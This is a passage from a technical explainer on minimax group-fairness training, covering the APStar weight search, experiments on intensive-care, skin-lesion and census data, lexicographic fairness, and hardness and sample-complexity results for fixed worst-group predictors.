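Here p(x|a) is how common the record x is in group a, and p(y|x,a) is the true probability of outcome y for members of group a with that record. The best prediction is an average of the groups' true probabilities, in which a group counts for more if its weight is higher or if the record is more common in it. When the weights equal the groups' shares of the population, the formula reduces to p(y|x), the target of ordinary training.

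The formula holds for log-loss and for the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the predicted probabilities and what happened, summed over the possible outcomes. With two outcomes it runs from 0 to 2, and a fifty-fifty guess always scores 0.5. Under the Brier score, the risk of group a splits into two parts:

Rₐ(h) = average of ‖y − p(y|x,a)‖² + average of ‖p(y|x,a) − h(x)‖²

The first part is the uncertainty that would remain even for someone who knew the group and its true probabilities, and the choice of weights doesn't affect it. The second part is the penalty for compromise, which arises because the group shares a model with others. Log-loss splits in the same way, with entropy as the first part and the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two distributions are, as the second. The penalty is zero for label-consistent groups and when group membership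 can be determined from the features. In both cases, groups can still have different risks because the first part can differ.

A small example shows the compromise. Suppose the records contain no useful information, and the outcome is "yes" for 80% of group 1 and 30% of group 2. The irreducible Brier scores are 0.32 and 0.42. If group 1 makes up 80% of the population, ordinary training produces a model that predicts a 70% chance of "yes" for everyone, which gives risks of 0.34 and 0.74. The minimax weights, 0.4 and 0.6, give a prediction of 50% and a risk of 0.50 for both groups. This lowers the worst risk by protecting group 2 from confident mistakes, but a prediction of 50% for everyone is too noncommittal to be useful to anybody.

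### Searching for the weights

The remaining task is to find the minimax weights. Martinez and colleagues give two reasons not to use gradient descent on the worst-group risk as a function of the weights. Computing the gradient requires accurate estimates of the probabilities in the formula, and the function can have local minima, where no small change of weights lowers the risk although a larger one would. The two-model example from the earlier sections has a simple local minimum of this kind. Every weight on group 1 above one half selects model 1, so the worst-group error is constant at 0.40 and the gradient is zero, which leaves no way to tell from it whether to raise or lower the weight.

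Their alternative, Approximate Projection onto Star Sets (APStar), needs only the group risks themselves. It keeps a target, the lowest worst-group risk found so far, and looks for weights that bring every group below it. Once a group is below the target, shifting more weight onto that group keeps it there. The algorithm therefore pushes weight towards the groups that are not yet below it:

1. Train a model with the current weights and measure each group's risk on validation data, which the training did not use.
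2. Flag every group whose risk is at or above the target.
3. Move the weights part of the way towards an equal split among the flagged groups, and retrain.
4. If the new worst-group risk beats the target, save the model and lower the target. Otherwise make the next step smaller.

With the setting used in the experiments, the new weights are K/(K+1) times the old weights plus 1/(K+1) times the equal split. The counter K starts at 1 and grows by 1 with each update, but a new best result can reset it to a smaller value, which makes the steps larger again. Unlike the exponential rule in MinimaxFair, this update does not depend on how far a group is above the target.

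The table follows APStar on the example with no useful records, starting from equal weights.

| Update | Weight on group 1 | Weight on group 2 | Predicted chance of "yes" | Risk of group 1 | Risk of group 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.550 | 0.445 | 0.545 |
| 1 | 0.250 | 0.750 | 0.425 | 0.601 | 0.451 |
| 2 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.550 | 0.445 | 0.545 |
| 3 | 0.375 | 0.625 | 0.488 | 0.515 | 0.490 |

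The first step overshoots, the second undoes it, and the third is short enough to land near the minimax weights of 0.4 and 0.6. The worst risk is then 0.515, compared with an optimum of 0.50. Martinez and colleagues allowed APStar at most 20 updates when it trained neural networks directly, far fewer than the thousands of rounds in MinimaxFair's guarantee.

The original paper on APStar analyses the algorithm's convergence in an appendix but doesn't prove that it always converges. The appendix shows that the weights always remain valid, that the steps shrink towards zero while no better model is found, and that the search can still reach any weights given enough updates. It also shows that the search can't get stuck at one of the equal splits it moves towards, unless those weights beat the target. APStar's inventors acknowledge there that a full proof would have to rule out cycles, and in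 the paper's discussion they ask for a formal proof or a counterexample. Diana and colleagues are therefore wrong to write that the inventors provide no convergence analysis, but right that APStar lacks a guarantee like MinimaxFair's.

They also object that APStar relies on knowing the distributions behind the data. This objection applies only to the plug-in version, which estimates the probabilities used in the closed-form formula. The other version, joint estimation, trains one network on the weighted loss without these estimates.

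The evidence that APStar converges is experimental. Martinez and colleagues generated random three-group problems by drawing the regions of weights in which each group would be below the target. APStar found a solution every time, on average in fewer steps than random search or a multiplicative rule like MinimaxFair's. The regions were geometric shapes with the properties the theory requires, so the test leaves out the errors of real training. APStar never combines the models it trains, so it can miss the best mixture if the model class isn't convex. In the two-model example, it would return model 2, with a worst-group error of 0.35.

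### Intensive care

One experiment in the 2020 paper uses MIMIC-III, a database of intensive-care records from the Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center. A neural network used the 10,000 most frequent words in the notes from the first 48 hours to predict whether a patient would die. Martinez and colleagues formed eight groups by crossing age (under or over 55), ethnicity (white or non-white) and outcome (survived or died). The largest group, older white patients who survived, made up 57% of the data. The smallest, younger non-white patients who died, made up 0.4%. The table gives averages over five random splits, measured on held-out patients. Balanced training draws equally from every group.

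| Training | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy | Average Brier score | Worst-group Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.5% | 19.0% | 0.16 | 1.05 |
| Balanced | 79.4% | 66.8% | 0.28 | 0.42 |
| Minimax | 76.2% | 72.6% | 0.32 | 0.35 |

The ordinary model's worst-group Brier score was about twice that of a fifty-fifty guess, so it tended to give the wrong outcome a high probability for those patients. Minimax training raised worst-group accuracy by 53.6 percentage points and lowered average accuracy by 13.3. Simple balancing, which requires no search for weights, raised worst-group accuracy by 47.8 points. The search added the other 5.8 points but lowered average accuracy by 3.2 points more than balancing did.

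These numbers are less informative about age and ethnicity than they seem, because the groups are defined partly by whether the patient died, which is the outcome the model predicts. The ordinary model correctly predicted the outcome for 98% of survivors. Among older patients who died, it did so for 19% of those who were non-white and 21% of those who were white. The gap between survivors and patients who died is much larger than the gap between ethnic groups. In effect, the experiment addresses class imbalance, the tendency of a model to neglect a rare outcome. A hospital could get much of the same result by lowering the predicted risk at which the model raises an alarm.

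The group accuracies imply that about 110 of every 1,000 patients died. The ordinary model identifies around 25 of those 110 and raises about 15 false alarms, while the minimax model identifies around 80 and raises about 210 false alarms. Whether that is an improvement depends on what doctors do after an alarm, which worst-group accuracy doesn't take into account. If they only take a second look, 55 more correct warnings may well justify 195 more false ones. If they start a risky treatment or discuss withdrawing care, the extra false alarms could do great harm.

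Martinez and colleagues defend using outcomes as groups because the ordinary model performed poorly for patients who died. This choice also demonstrates a strength of the method, since nobody knows a patient's outcome at prediction time and the minimax model doesn't need it. But the choice makes some of the comparisons uneven. Two earlier fairness methods, by Zafar and colleagues and by Kamishima and colleagues, had worst-group accuracies of only 32% and 25%, but they received only age and ethnicity as protected attributes, so they weren't set up to treat deaths differently.

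The paper also tests the suggestion that a policymaker who wants equality should start from the minimax model and degrade it. Adjusting the model to equalise accuracy across age and ethnicity reduced the gap between the best and worst of the eight groups from 17.1 to 11.4 points. Average accuracy fell from 76.2% to 72.4%, and even the worst group's accuracy fell slightly, from 72.6% to 72.0%.

A second medical test uses HAM10000, a collection of over 10,000 images of skin lesions with seven diagnoses. The ordinary model showed no significant discrimination by age or race, so Martinez and colleagues used the diagnoses themselves as the groups. The irreducible part of the risk is then zero, because knowing a lesion's group means knowing its diagnosis, and every efficient model is a reweighting of the same predicted probabilities. Worst-group accuracy was 2.6% with ordinary training, 52.6% with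 balanced training and 56.9% with the minimax method, while average accuracy was 78.5%, 70.1% and 64.7%, respectively. Compared with ordinary training, the minimax method raised accuracy on melanoma, a dangerous cancer, from 44% to 67.5%, but lowered accuracy on ordinary moles, which made up two-thirds of the images, from 94% to 64%.

### Half a point on income

The gains almost disappear when the group definitions don't include the outcome being predicted. The Adult data set, from the 1994 US census, records whether each of 32,561 people earned more than $50,000. With sex as the group and logistic regression as the model, ordinary training classified 92.3% of the women and 80.5% of the men correctly. Minimax training classified 91.9% and 81.0% correctly. The men's gain of half a percentage point is about the size of the variation between random splits of the data. A neural network raised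 the men's accuracy to 81.3%, and the two earlier methods mentioned above reached 80.9%. With four groups, defined by sex and ethnicity, the worst group's accuracy under logistic regression was 80.6% with or without the minimax rule.

This can happen when the penalty for compromise is already small. Reweighting can then remove little of the men's error, and no choice of weights can remove the rest. The result also illustrates the mismatch with Rawls, because the minimax rule here protects men, the higher-paid group. The model had lower error on women, probably because so few of them in the data earned over $50,000 that their incomes were easier to guess.

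### Breaking ties below the worst-off group

Restricting the choice to the Pareto front settles most ties when there are two groups, but with three or more it can leave many minimax models. Suppose one model has group errors of 0.30, 0.28 and 0.10, and another has 0.30, 0.15 and 0.12. If no model can bring the first group's error below 0.30, both are minimax models, and neither dominates the other. Choosing the one with the lower average error, as MinimaxFairRelaxed does when the ceiling equals the minimax value, favours the first model if the third group is large enough. The second group's error is then nearly twice what it would be under the second model, while the third group's is 0.02 lower.

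In *Lexicographically Fair Learning*, Diana, Gill and colleagues (2021) break such ties the way Rawls's refinement does. Among all minimax models, they choose the one with the lowest second-highest group error, then break any remaining ties by the third-highest, and so on. This rule selects the second model in the example.

The exact rule is very sensitive to small inaccuracies. Suppose we can mix two models, one with group errors of 0.5, 0.5 and 0, and the other with 0.502, 0 and 0.5. Only the first is a minimax model, because any use of the second raises the worst error above 0.5. The lexicographic solution is therefore 0.5, 0.5 and 0. If a program overestimates the minimax value by 0.001, it allows errors up to 0.501. An equal mixture of the models then becomes acceptable, with errors of 0.501, 0.25 and 0.25, and it has the lowest second-highest error of any allowed mixture. The second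 group's error has halved, while the third group's has risen from 0 to 0.25. Real training procedures and estimates from finite samples cannot avoid inaccuracies of this size. A definition that requires every error on the sorted list to be close to its exact lexicographic value would reject the mixture, even though the program's mistake was tiny.

The stable definition fixes this by allowing a small slack at each level. It compares the next error on the list with the lowest achievable by any model within the earlier slack, instead of with the exact value. The equal mixture then counts as approximately fair, which seems right. One could even prefer it to the exact solution, since it raises the worst-off group's error by only a thousandth and lowers the second group's by a quarter.

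A limit on the second-highest error also makes training computationally harder because it isn't convex. Models with errors of (0.4, 0) and (0, 0.4) both have a second-highest error of 0, but their equal mixture has one of 0.2. Diana and colleagues therefore limit sums of errors. No single group's error may exceed the first value on the target list, no two groups' errors may add up to more than the first two values, and so on for every set of groups. If two models satisfy these limits, so does any mixture of them. With 20 groups there are 184,756 sets of ten groups alone, but a program can find the most badly broken limit without checking every set, by sorting the errors and adding up the largest ones. The algorithm is again a game between a learner and an opponent that enforces the limits. It is provably efficient when the loss is convex in the model's parameters, as in linear and logistic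 regression, and otherwise needs a weighted-training oracle. The stable definition also carries over from the training sample to new data if every group's sample is large enough.

### Minimax as a baseline

Recent work on Pareto methods treats the minimax model as one of many points on the front. Tanji, Vaiter and Laguel (2026), in *Fairness-Informed Pareto Optimization*, let the user name a fairness metric and then search for the efficient model that scores best on it. The lower level of their method, BADR, trains a model with given group weights, as in APStar, and the upper level adjusts the weights to improve the metric.

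They compared BADR with minimax training on 102 US census data sets on employment and commuting. The unfairness metric compared predictions for men and women with similar outcomes. On test data, unfairness averaged 0.295 for BADR, 0.337 for the minimax model and 0.343 for uniform sampling, while all three had an accuracy of about 76%. In 40 regression runs, where the metric was demographic parity (the requirement that predictions not depend on group), the minimax model again did only slightly better than uniform sampling, at 1.07 against 1.10, and BADR reached 0.87. Lowering the worst loss evidently does little for these other kinds of fairness. The comparison can't show whether the minimax model failed to reduce worst-group error, because they scored the models on the metric that BADR optimises and didn't report that error.

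Tanji and colleagues also state that every minimax model is efficient if the group losses are convex, which would make the explicit restriction to the front unnecessary, but convexity alone isn't enough. Suppose a model has one parameter w, with a loss of w² for group 1 and a constant loss of 0.3 for group 2. Both losses are convex, and every w with w² ≤ 0.3 is a minimax solution, but only w = 0 is efficient. The claim holds if the losses are strictly convex, meaning that the average of two different models always has a lower loss than the average of their losses. If there were two minimax models, their average would then have a lower worst-group loss than either, which is impossible. The minimax model is therefore unique and efficient, and a lexicographic rule has no ties to break. The experiments with BADR meet this condition because they add a penalty on the squared size of the parameters.

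*Scalable Min-Max Optimization via Primal-Dual Exact Pareto Optimization* (Park, Vlaski and Hanzo, 2025) is about speed. The simplest way to minimise a maximum is to improve whichever objective is currently worst, as the sampling method of Abernethy and colleagues does. Near the solution, however, the worst objective keeps changing, and the model swings back and forth. Park and colleagues avoid this by looking for a model that gives all groups the same risk and that no other model improves on for every group. Such a model is minimax, because any model with a lower maximum risk would be better for every group. Their algorithm, EPO-AL, lowers the average risk while gradually tightening a requirement that the risks be equal. In simulations with artificial loss functions, it handled a growing number of objectives much better than the simple method did.

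The weakness of this approach is that it requires equal risks. If one group is harder to predict for reasons no model can remove, there may be no equal-risk model that meets the condition, and then the algorithm can't converge. A bad model may also qualify. The sabotaged model from the earlier example, with errors of 0.30 on both groups, passes the test because no model brings group 2's error below 0.30. The better model, with errors of 0.10 and 0.30, fails because its errors are unequal.

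## Why a single exact minimax model is hard to compute

MinimaxFair returns a random mixture of models and relies on a weighted-training oracle, while APStar returns a single model but lacks a convergence proof. Finding one fixed model with the lowest possible worst-group error is difficult for three reasons. For simple classes such as linear classifiers, minimising the number of mistakes is hard even with one group, so an efficient oracle may not exist. For neural networks, training can stop at a model that no small change would improve, even though a better one exists. And even with a perfect oracle and full knowledge of every group, in some cases no efficient algorithm can find the best fixed set of answers.

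In the technical sense used here, a problem is hard if no efficient algorithm solves every instance of it. An algorithm is efficient, or polynomial-time, if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. Proofs of hardness usually assume that P ≠ NP, the widely believed but unproven statement that for some problems a computer can check a proposed solution quickly but can't always find one quickly.

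### Counting mistakes

With only one group, the minimax model is the model with the fewest mistakes, so the minimax problem is at least as hard as ordinary training. A linear classifier multiplies each feature by a coefficient, adds up the results and predicts "yes" if the total passes a threshold. The inputs it classifies as "yes" lie on one side of a flat boundary, so theorists call it a half-space.

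For two features and 1,000 people, a straight line can divide the data in about a million ways, and a computer can try them all. With 20 features, the number exceeds 10⁴¹. A cleverer search might avoid trying them all, but if P ≠ NP, no efficient search finds the best division for every data set. *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (Servedio, 2025) surveys the results. Under the same assumption, even when some linear classifier gets 99% of the data right, no efficient algorithm can always find one that gets 51% right, and giving everyone the more common answer already gets at least 50%.

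*Agnostic Learning of Monomials by Halfspaces is Hard* (2010) proves the same result even for data that nearly fit a much simpler rule, such as "yes if features 3, 8 and 12 are all present", so the difficulty doesn't come from the good model being complicated.

These theorems apply to algorithms that must return a half-space. *Complexity Theoretic Limitations on Learning Halfspaces* (2015) points out that no proof of hardness from P ≠ NP exists for algorithms that may return any kind of predictor. The evidence for hardness in that case rests on stronger assumptions, some of them from cryptography. *Privacy for Free in Efficient Agnostic Halfspace Learning* (2026) still describes the problem as hard for arbitrary data, even when the aim is only to do slightly better than guessing.

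Assumptions about the data make the problem much easier. If the features follow a standard normal distribution, an algorithm from 2008 comes close to the best half-space by fitting a polynomial to the labels, and according to *Agnostic learning in (almost) optimal time via Gaussian surface area* (2026) it remains the standard choice. But its running time is polynomial only for a fixed accuracy. To get within α of the lowest error, a broad family of algorithms needs time that grows as the number of features raised to a power proportional to 1/α², so halving α quadruples the power.

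Efficient algorithms can also recover a half-space from noisy labels when the noise is purely random, meaning that each label flips with the same probability, below one half. Pooled data from several groups are less likely to have this kind of noise, because a model that suits one group may make systematic mistakes on another.

Developers who settle for multiaccuracy, a fairness condition that looks weaker, would not avoid the computational difficulty, because achieving it is about as hard as nearly minimising mistakes. Multiaccuracy requires a predictor's errors to be nearly uncorrelated with every model in the class. Researchers already knew how to build a multiaccurate predictor from a procedure that nearly minimises mistakes. *Agnostic Learning by Imitating* (Casacuberta, Gopalan and colleagues, 2026) proved the converse, that an efficient algorithm for multiaccuracy can be used to nearly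 minimise mistakes by calling it on the order of 1/ε⁵ times for an accuracy of ε.

For linear classifiers, then, an efficient version of the oracle that MinimaxFair assumes probably can't exist for error rates.

### Training that stops too early

Log-loss avoids the problem of counting mistakes, but it is convex only for some models. For a neural network with parameters w, the minimax problem is

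minimise over w the maximum over λ of the sum over groups of λₖ × Rₖ(w)

where the weights λ are non-negative and add up to 1. The regulator's side is easy, because the sum is linear in the weights. The learner's side is not, because the loss can have many separate valleys as w varies.

The usual method is gradient descent ascent, which repeatedly moves the model w a small step downhill and the group weights λ a small step uphill. *Two-Timescale Gradient Descent Ascent Algorithms for Nonconvex Minimax Optimization* (Lin, Jin and Jordan, 2024) shows that this works in a limited sense if the model's steps are much smaller than the weights' steps, so that the weights have time to follow whichever group is currently worst off. The method then efficiently finds an approximately stationary point of the worst-group loss, where no small change to the model would lower that loss appreciably.

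An efficient algorithm can still need a lot of computation. *On Gradient Descent Ascent for Nonconvex-Concave Minimax Problems* (2019) gives bounds on computation that grow as 1/ε⁶ when the program computes exact gradients and as 1/ε⁸ when it estimates them from random samples. Halving the tolerance ε multiplies the first bound by 64 and the second by 256.

A stationary point may also be far from a minimax model. Suppose that, as a single parameter increases, the worst-group loss falls to 0.40, rises to 0.50 and then falls to 0.25. A program that starts near the first minimum will stop at 0.40, and it cannot detect the lower minimum from there. APStar tries to avoid a different kind of local minimum, which arises as the group weights vary. A network can get stuck at a poor minimum even when the group weights are exactly right.

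Much stronger negative results hold for games in which the opponent's side is also irregular. *The Complexity of Constrained Min-Max Optimization* (Daskalakis, Skoulakis and Zampetakis, 2020) showed that it is NP-hard to decide whether such a game has even an approximate solution. An approximate local solution exists if the tolerance is large enough, but finding one is as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium, a problem with no known efficient algorithm. The proof used constraints that tied the two players' choices together. *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints* (Bernasconi and Castiglioni, 2026) proved that finding a local solution is just as hard when each player chooses freely within fixed limits.

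Neither theorem applies to a fixed list of groups, because the group weights enter the objective linearly. They would be relevant if the regulator were a neural network that searched for people the model serves badly.

### Drawing one model from the mixture

Even if training is easy and a perfect oracle exists, removing the randomness is still difficult. A developer could draw one model from the final mixture and use it for everybody, but in the earlier two-model example this raises the worst-group error from 0.25 to 0.35 or 0.40.

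A single model drawn from a mixture can have a far higher worst-group error than the mixture itself. Larsen, Montasser and Zhivotovskiy (2024), in *Derandomizing Multi-Distribution Learning*, give an example in which k now stands for the number of groups. Group i contains only copies of a single record, xᵢ, and the right answer is always "yes". There are also k models, and model i is wrong only at xᵢ, where it answers "no". An equal mixture of the models has an error of 1/k on every group. But each model is wrong about every record in one group, so its worst-group error is 1. With 100 groups, drawing a single model raises the worst-group error from 1% to 100%.

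The only general guarantee for a single model drawn from the mixture is weak. With probability at least one half, its worst-group error is at most 2k times the mixture's, where k is the number of groups. For five groups and a mixture error of 0.10, this bound is 1, which every model meets.

A majority vote among the models would solve this example whenever k is at least 3, since only one model is wrong on each record. But the vote fails in other cases, and according to the main theorem of Larsen and colleagues, every other efficient way of combining the models also fails in some cases.

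### The theorem

In the theorem, d is the VC dimension of the model class, a measure of its richness. It is the largest number of points the class can shatter. A class shatters a set of points if, for every way of assigning "yes" and "no" to them, some model in the class gives exactly those answers. Linear classifiers with m features have a VC dimension of m + 1.

The assumption is that BPP ≠ NP. BPP is the class of problems that an efficient randomized algorithm can answer correctly with probability at least two-thirds on every input. Most theorists believe that BPP = P, meaning that randomness does not let efficient algorithms solve more problems. If so, the assumption is equivalent to P ≠ NP.

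Let n be the smallest of d, k and 1/ε, and suppose that n points shattered by the class can be found in polynomial time, which is easy for linear classifiers. If an algorithm returns, with probability at least 2/3, a fixed predictor whose worst-group error is within ε of that of the best single model in the class, then either its training time or the time its predictor takes to answer must grow faster than any power of n.

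The condition on prediction time is needed because an algorithm could otherwise postpone the whole search until someone asked for a prediction. The predictor may take any form, including one outside the class. The theorem also holds when weighted training is easy and the algorithm knows every group's distribution exactly, so neither a better oracle nor more data would help.

### From balanced colourings to groups

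The proof starts from a problem called discrepancy minimisation. The input is an n × n table of zeros and ones. Each column represents a point, and each row represents the set of points where it has a one. The task is to colour every point +1 or −1 so that the sum of the colours in each set is as close to zero as possible.

Charikar, Newman and Nikolov proved in 2011 that it is NP-hard to distinguish tables in which some colouring makes every row sum to zero from tables in which every colouring leaves some row with a sum of at least c√n in absolute value. Here c is a fixed positive constant.

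Larsen and colleagues turn such a table into a minimax problem. They match the columns to n points that the class shatters, and make two groups from each row. Both groups consist of the row's points in equal proportions, but the right answer is always "yes" in one group and always "no" in the other. A fixed predictor amounts to a colouring, with +1 for "yes" and −1 for "no". If a row has m points and its colours add up to s, the predictor's errors on the row's two groups are

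1/2 − s/(2m) and 1/2 + s/(2m)

A balanced colouring has s = 0 in every row, so every group has an error of exactly 1/2. If no balanced colouring exists, some row has a sum of at least c√n in absolute value. Since m is at most n, one of that row's groups has an error of at least

1/2 + c√n/(2n) = 1/2 + c/(2√n)

An algorithm that finds the best fixed predictor to within less than c/(2√n) would therefore reveal which kind of table it had received, because one could check whether the predictor's worst-group error falls below that threshold. If the algorithm were efficient, it would solve an NP-hard problem efficiently, which the assumption rules out.

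Weighted training is trivial in this construction, since the best answer at each point is the label with more weight there. A good randomised model is also trivial to find, because answering every case with a fresh coin flip gives every group an expected error of 1/2.

A table with three points and the rows {1,2}, {2,3} and {1,3} shows why a coin flip can beat any fixed set of answers. There are six groups, two for each row.

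| Answers at points 1, 2 and 3 | Errors of the {1,2} groups | Errors of the {2,3} groups | Errors of the {1,3} groups | Worst-group error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes, yes, yes | 0 and 1 | 0 and 1 | 0 and 1 | 1 |
| yes, yes, no | 0 and 1 | 1/2 and 1/2 | 1/2 and 1/2 | 1 |
| yes, no, yes | 1/2 and 1/2 | 1/2 and 1/2 | 0 and 1 | 1 |
| no, yes, yes | 1/2 and 1/2 | 0 and 1 | 1/2 and 1/2 | 1 |
| A fresh coin flip each time | 1/2 and 1/2 | 1/2 and 1/2 | 1/2 and 1/2 | 1/2 |

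The other four labellings swap "yes" and "no" and give the same worst-group error. With three points and two answers, at least two points must share an answer. Those two points form a row, and one of that row's groups gets only wrong answers.

No amount of computation would help here, because no good fixed labelling exists. But with four points and the rows {1,2}, {2,3}, {3,4} and {1,4}, alternating the answers gives every group an error of 1/2. When every row has two points, a computer can easily tell whether a good labelling exists by fixing one answer and working out the others row by row. The hard tables have rows with many points, where one answer no longer determines the next.

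### Few groups, or a looser tolerance

The theorem is about what happens as n grows, and a large n requires a rich model class, many groups and a small tolerance. The proof uses tables with at most k/2 rows, so eight groups give at most four rows and four points, which have only 16 possible labellings. Most of the experiments described so far have between two and a dozen groups, so the theorem has no bearing on their difficulty.

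If there are few groups and many different records, very little randomness may be necessary. If a developer knows the groups' distributions and can list all the possible records, choosing the best probability of answering "yes" to each record is a linear program, which a computer can solve efficiently. With k groups, it always has an optimal solution in which at most k − 1 records have a probability other than 0 or 1. For example, with three groups and 100,000 records that are equally common in each, at most two records need a random answer. Replacing those two random answers with fixed ones changes no group's error by more than 0.00002. This suggests that the obstacle comes from having many groups with conflicting demands. The linear program isn't a practical training method, though, because real records are usually too varied to list and nobody knows their exact distribution.

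The tolerance matters just as much. Suppose a table has 10,000 points, with 5,000 of them in each row. If a developer flips a coin once for each point and uses the results as fixed predictions, every group's error will more likely than not be within about 0.033 of one half. The theorem's gap of c/(2√n) is at most 0.005 here, because c is at most 1. The hard part here is removing the last three percentage points of error, and most test sets couldn't reliably detect the final half-point.

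Larsen and colleagues show that the problem stays hard when the optimal error is well below 1/2, which may seem closer to practice. They lower the optimum by adding an easy record that makes up most of every group. For a given tolerance, the tables then have to be smaller. Lowering the optimum from 0.50 to 0.05 reduces the largest possible n by a factor of 100 when the tolerance limits n. If some model in the class makes no mistakes on any group, however, efficient algorithms can find a good fixed predictor.

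### When the groups agree about each record

The construction relies on the same record always meaning "yes" in one group and "no" in the other, so no fixed answer suits both. This cannot happen with label-consistent groups, where people with the same record have the same chance of a "yes" outcome whichever group they belong to, even if the groups contain different mixes of records. For these groups, Larsen and colleagues give an efficient way to turn a randomised model into a fixed predictor.

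The method draws a model at random separately for each record, instead of once for everybody, and keeps that model's answer. Lucky and unlucky draws tend to cancel out. In a group with 10,000 equally common records, this rounding typically changes the group's error by at most about half a percentage point.

Cancellation fails when one record is very common. Suppose it makes up half of a group, its outcome is always "yes", and the mixture answers "yes" 75% of the time. That record adds 0.125 to the group's error under the mixture, but after rounding it adds either 0 or 0.50. The algorithm avoids the gamble by checking the outcomes of common records:

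1. Train a randomised model to within ε/2 of the target.
2. Draw a fresh sample from each group. Wherever the outcomes for a record lean clearly towards "yes" or "no", fix the majority answer.
3. For every other record, draw a model from the mixture and fix its answer.

Step 2 is safe because label consistency means that the more common outcome in one group is also the more common one in the others. The records left for step 3 are rare or have outcomes close to evenly split, so a wrong answer on any one of them adds little error. With high probability, the fixed predictor's worst-group error is within ε of the best single model's.

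The predictor can avoid storing an answer for every possible record by using a hash function, a formula that assigns each record a random-looking number that never changes. It answers "yes" if that number is below the mixture's probability of "yes" for that record. Two people with identical records therefore get the same answer, which removes one objection to randomised models. But two people with almost identical records can still get different answers for no reason anyone could explain to them. The resulting predictor is also outside the original model class, so a developer who chose linear models because they are easy to inspect loses that advantage.

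Whether real groups are label-consistent depends on what the records contain. If biased policing makes one group more likely to be arrested for the same behaviour, two defendants from different groups can have the same record but different chances of rearrest. Adding group membership to the features makes the groups consistent, because people from different groups then have different records. But developers in credit and insurance may not be allowed to use group membership.

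The proof assumes a finite number of possible records, which is true of anything a computer stores. *Sample-Optimal Multi-Group Learning with an ERM Oracle* (Okoroafor, 2026) extends the approach to infinitely many records and very large families of overlapping groups. The features determine group membership, so the groups are automatically label-consistent. The algorithm orders the records, cuts the list into cells that each contain a small share of the population, and fixes one random choice per cell. It handles very common records separately, as does the method of Larsen and colleagues.

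Okoroafor's general algorithm needs a stronger oracle, one that searches over groups and models jointly. This joint search can be NP-hard even when the groups and the models can each be searched quickly on their own. If each record belongs to only a few groups and a program can list them, an ordinary weighted-training oracle is enough.

### How much data a fixed model needs

For a single group, finding a model within ε of the best in a class of VC dimension d takes about d/ε² examples, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. Repeating this for k groups would take about dk/ε². Zhang, Zhan and colleagues (2023), in *Optimal Multi-Distribution Learning*, showed that about (d + k)/ε² examples are enough to train a randomised model for all k groups, which matches the known lower limit. With d = 100 and k = 50, that is about 150/ε² examples instead of 5,000/ε².

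The algorithm needs fewer samples because the groups share the d/ε² samples used to choose among models, and each group adds only about 1/ε² more to measure its error. It uses the same kind of game as MinimaxFair, but it decides during training which group to sample next, so it can collect more data from the groups that need it. *The sample complexity of multi-distribution learning* (Peng, 2023) reached almost the same bound at about the same time, but its algorithm takes exponential time even with an oracle.

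Awasthi, Haghtalab and Zhao (2023), in *The Sample Complexity of Multi-Distribution Learning for VC Classes*, had asked whether algorithms need to go outside the class to learn from so little data. Zhang and colleagues proved that they do. For some classes and groups, any algorithm that must return a single member of the class needs at least

dk / (240,000 × ε²)

examples on average. The theorem requires ε to be below 0.01 and d to be at least 2 log(8k). Up to logarithmic factors, an algorithm in this position can do no better in the worst case than to take a full-sized sample from every group.

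Because of the constant 240,000, this bound shows how the minimum grows but doesn't give a usable estimate of it. If d and k are equal, the proven minimum exceeds (d + k)/ε² only when both are above 480,000.

| Output | Data needed, up to constants and logarithms | Computation, given a weighted-training oracle |
|---|---|---|
| Randomised model | (d + k)/ε² | Efficient |
| Fixed predictor of any form, label-consistent groups | (d + k)/ε² | Efficient |
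| Fixed predictor of any form, arbitrary groups | At least (d + k)/ε²; whether this is enough is open | Hard if BPP ≠ NP |
| Fixed member of the class, arbitrary groups | dk/ε² in the worst case | Hard if BPP ≠ NP |

Some of the extra data is still needed even when the groups don't conflict. *Is Multi-Distribution Learning as Easy as PAC Learning* (Hanashiro, Shetty and Jaillet, 2026) assumes that one model in the class gives the more likely answer for every record in every group. The labels are noisy, but the chance that a label contradicts this model always stays below some limit under one half. The model is then the best one for every group, so randomising can't improve on it. With a single group and a constant noise level, learning takes only about d/ε examples instead of the usual d/ε².

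With k groups, one might hope for about (d + k)/ε. Hanashiro and colleagues prove that this is impossible. If a quarter of the labels are wrong, learning takes at least on the order of

d/ε + k × min(1/ε², d/ε)

examples, even if the algorithm may return a different model for each group. The extra cost comes from checking. To tell whether a model's error on a group is 0.25 or 0.25 + ε, one needs about 1/ε² examples from that group. The alternative is to learn the group separately for d/ε, which is cheaper when the class is simple.

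For ten groups, d = 1,000 and ε = 0.01, the formula gives 200,000 examples, ignoring constants, half of them for checking. Learning every group separately would take about a million, while about 101,000 would be enough if the labels had no noise.

The minimum number of examples rises again if each group's error must come within ε of the lowest possible for that group and that lowest error isn't known in advance. Hanashiro and colleagues prove that this adds a term of order k√d/ε, or about 32,000 examples here.

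## Thirty-six tabular data sets: how the answer depends on the model class

The hardness theorem for fixed predictors relies on groups that need different answers to the same record. A model that can distinguish the groups doesn't have to compromise between them. With a rich enough model class, ordinary training alone can therefore produce a minimax model, using a fraction of the computation that minimax training needs.

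### One population, three model classes

Suppose group A makes up 80% of a population and its outcome is always 0. Group B makes up the other 20%, and its outcome is 0.5 or 1.5 with equal chance. The loss is squared error. If a model predicts p for everyone, the group risks are

risk of A = p²

risk of B = (p − 1)² + 0.25

The 0.25 is noise, because Group B's outcomes are always 0.5 above or below their average of 1, and nothing in the data predicts which.

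The simplest model class contains only constants, which predict the same number for everyone. Ordinary training chooses the population average, 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.2, so group A's risk is 0.2² = 0.04 and group B's is 0.8² + 0.25 = 0.89. The minimax constant p makes the two risks equal. Solving p² = (p − 1)² + 0.25 gives p = 0.625, so both risks are 0.625², or about 0.39.

Now add a feature that names a person's group correctly 90% of the time. A model can predict one number, a, for people flagged as A and another, b, for people flagged as B. Of every 100 people, 74 have an A flag, and two of those belong to group B. The other 26 have a B flag, and 18 of those belong to group B. Ordinary training predicts the average outcome behind each flag, so a = 2/74 ≈ 0.03 and b = 18/26 ≈ 0.69. The group risks are

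risk of A = 0.9 × 0.03² + 0.1 × 0.69² ≈ 0.05

risk of B = 0.1 × 0.97² + 0.9 × 0.31² + 0.25 ≈ 0.43

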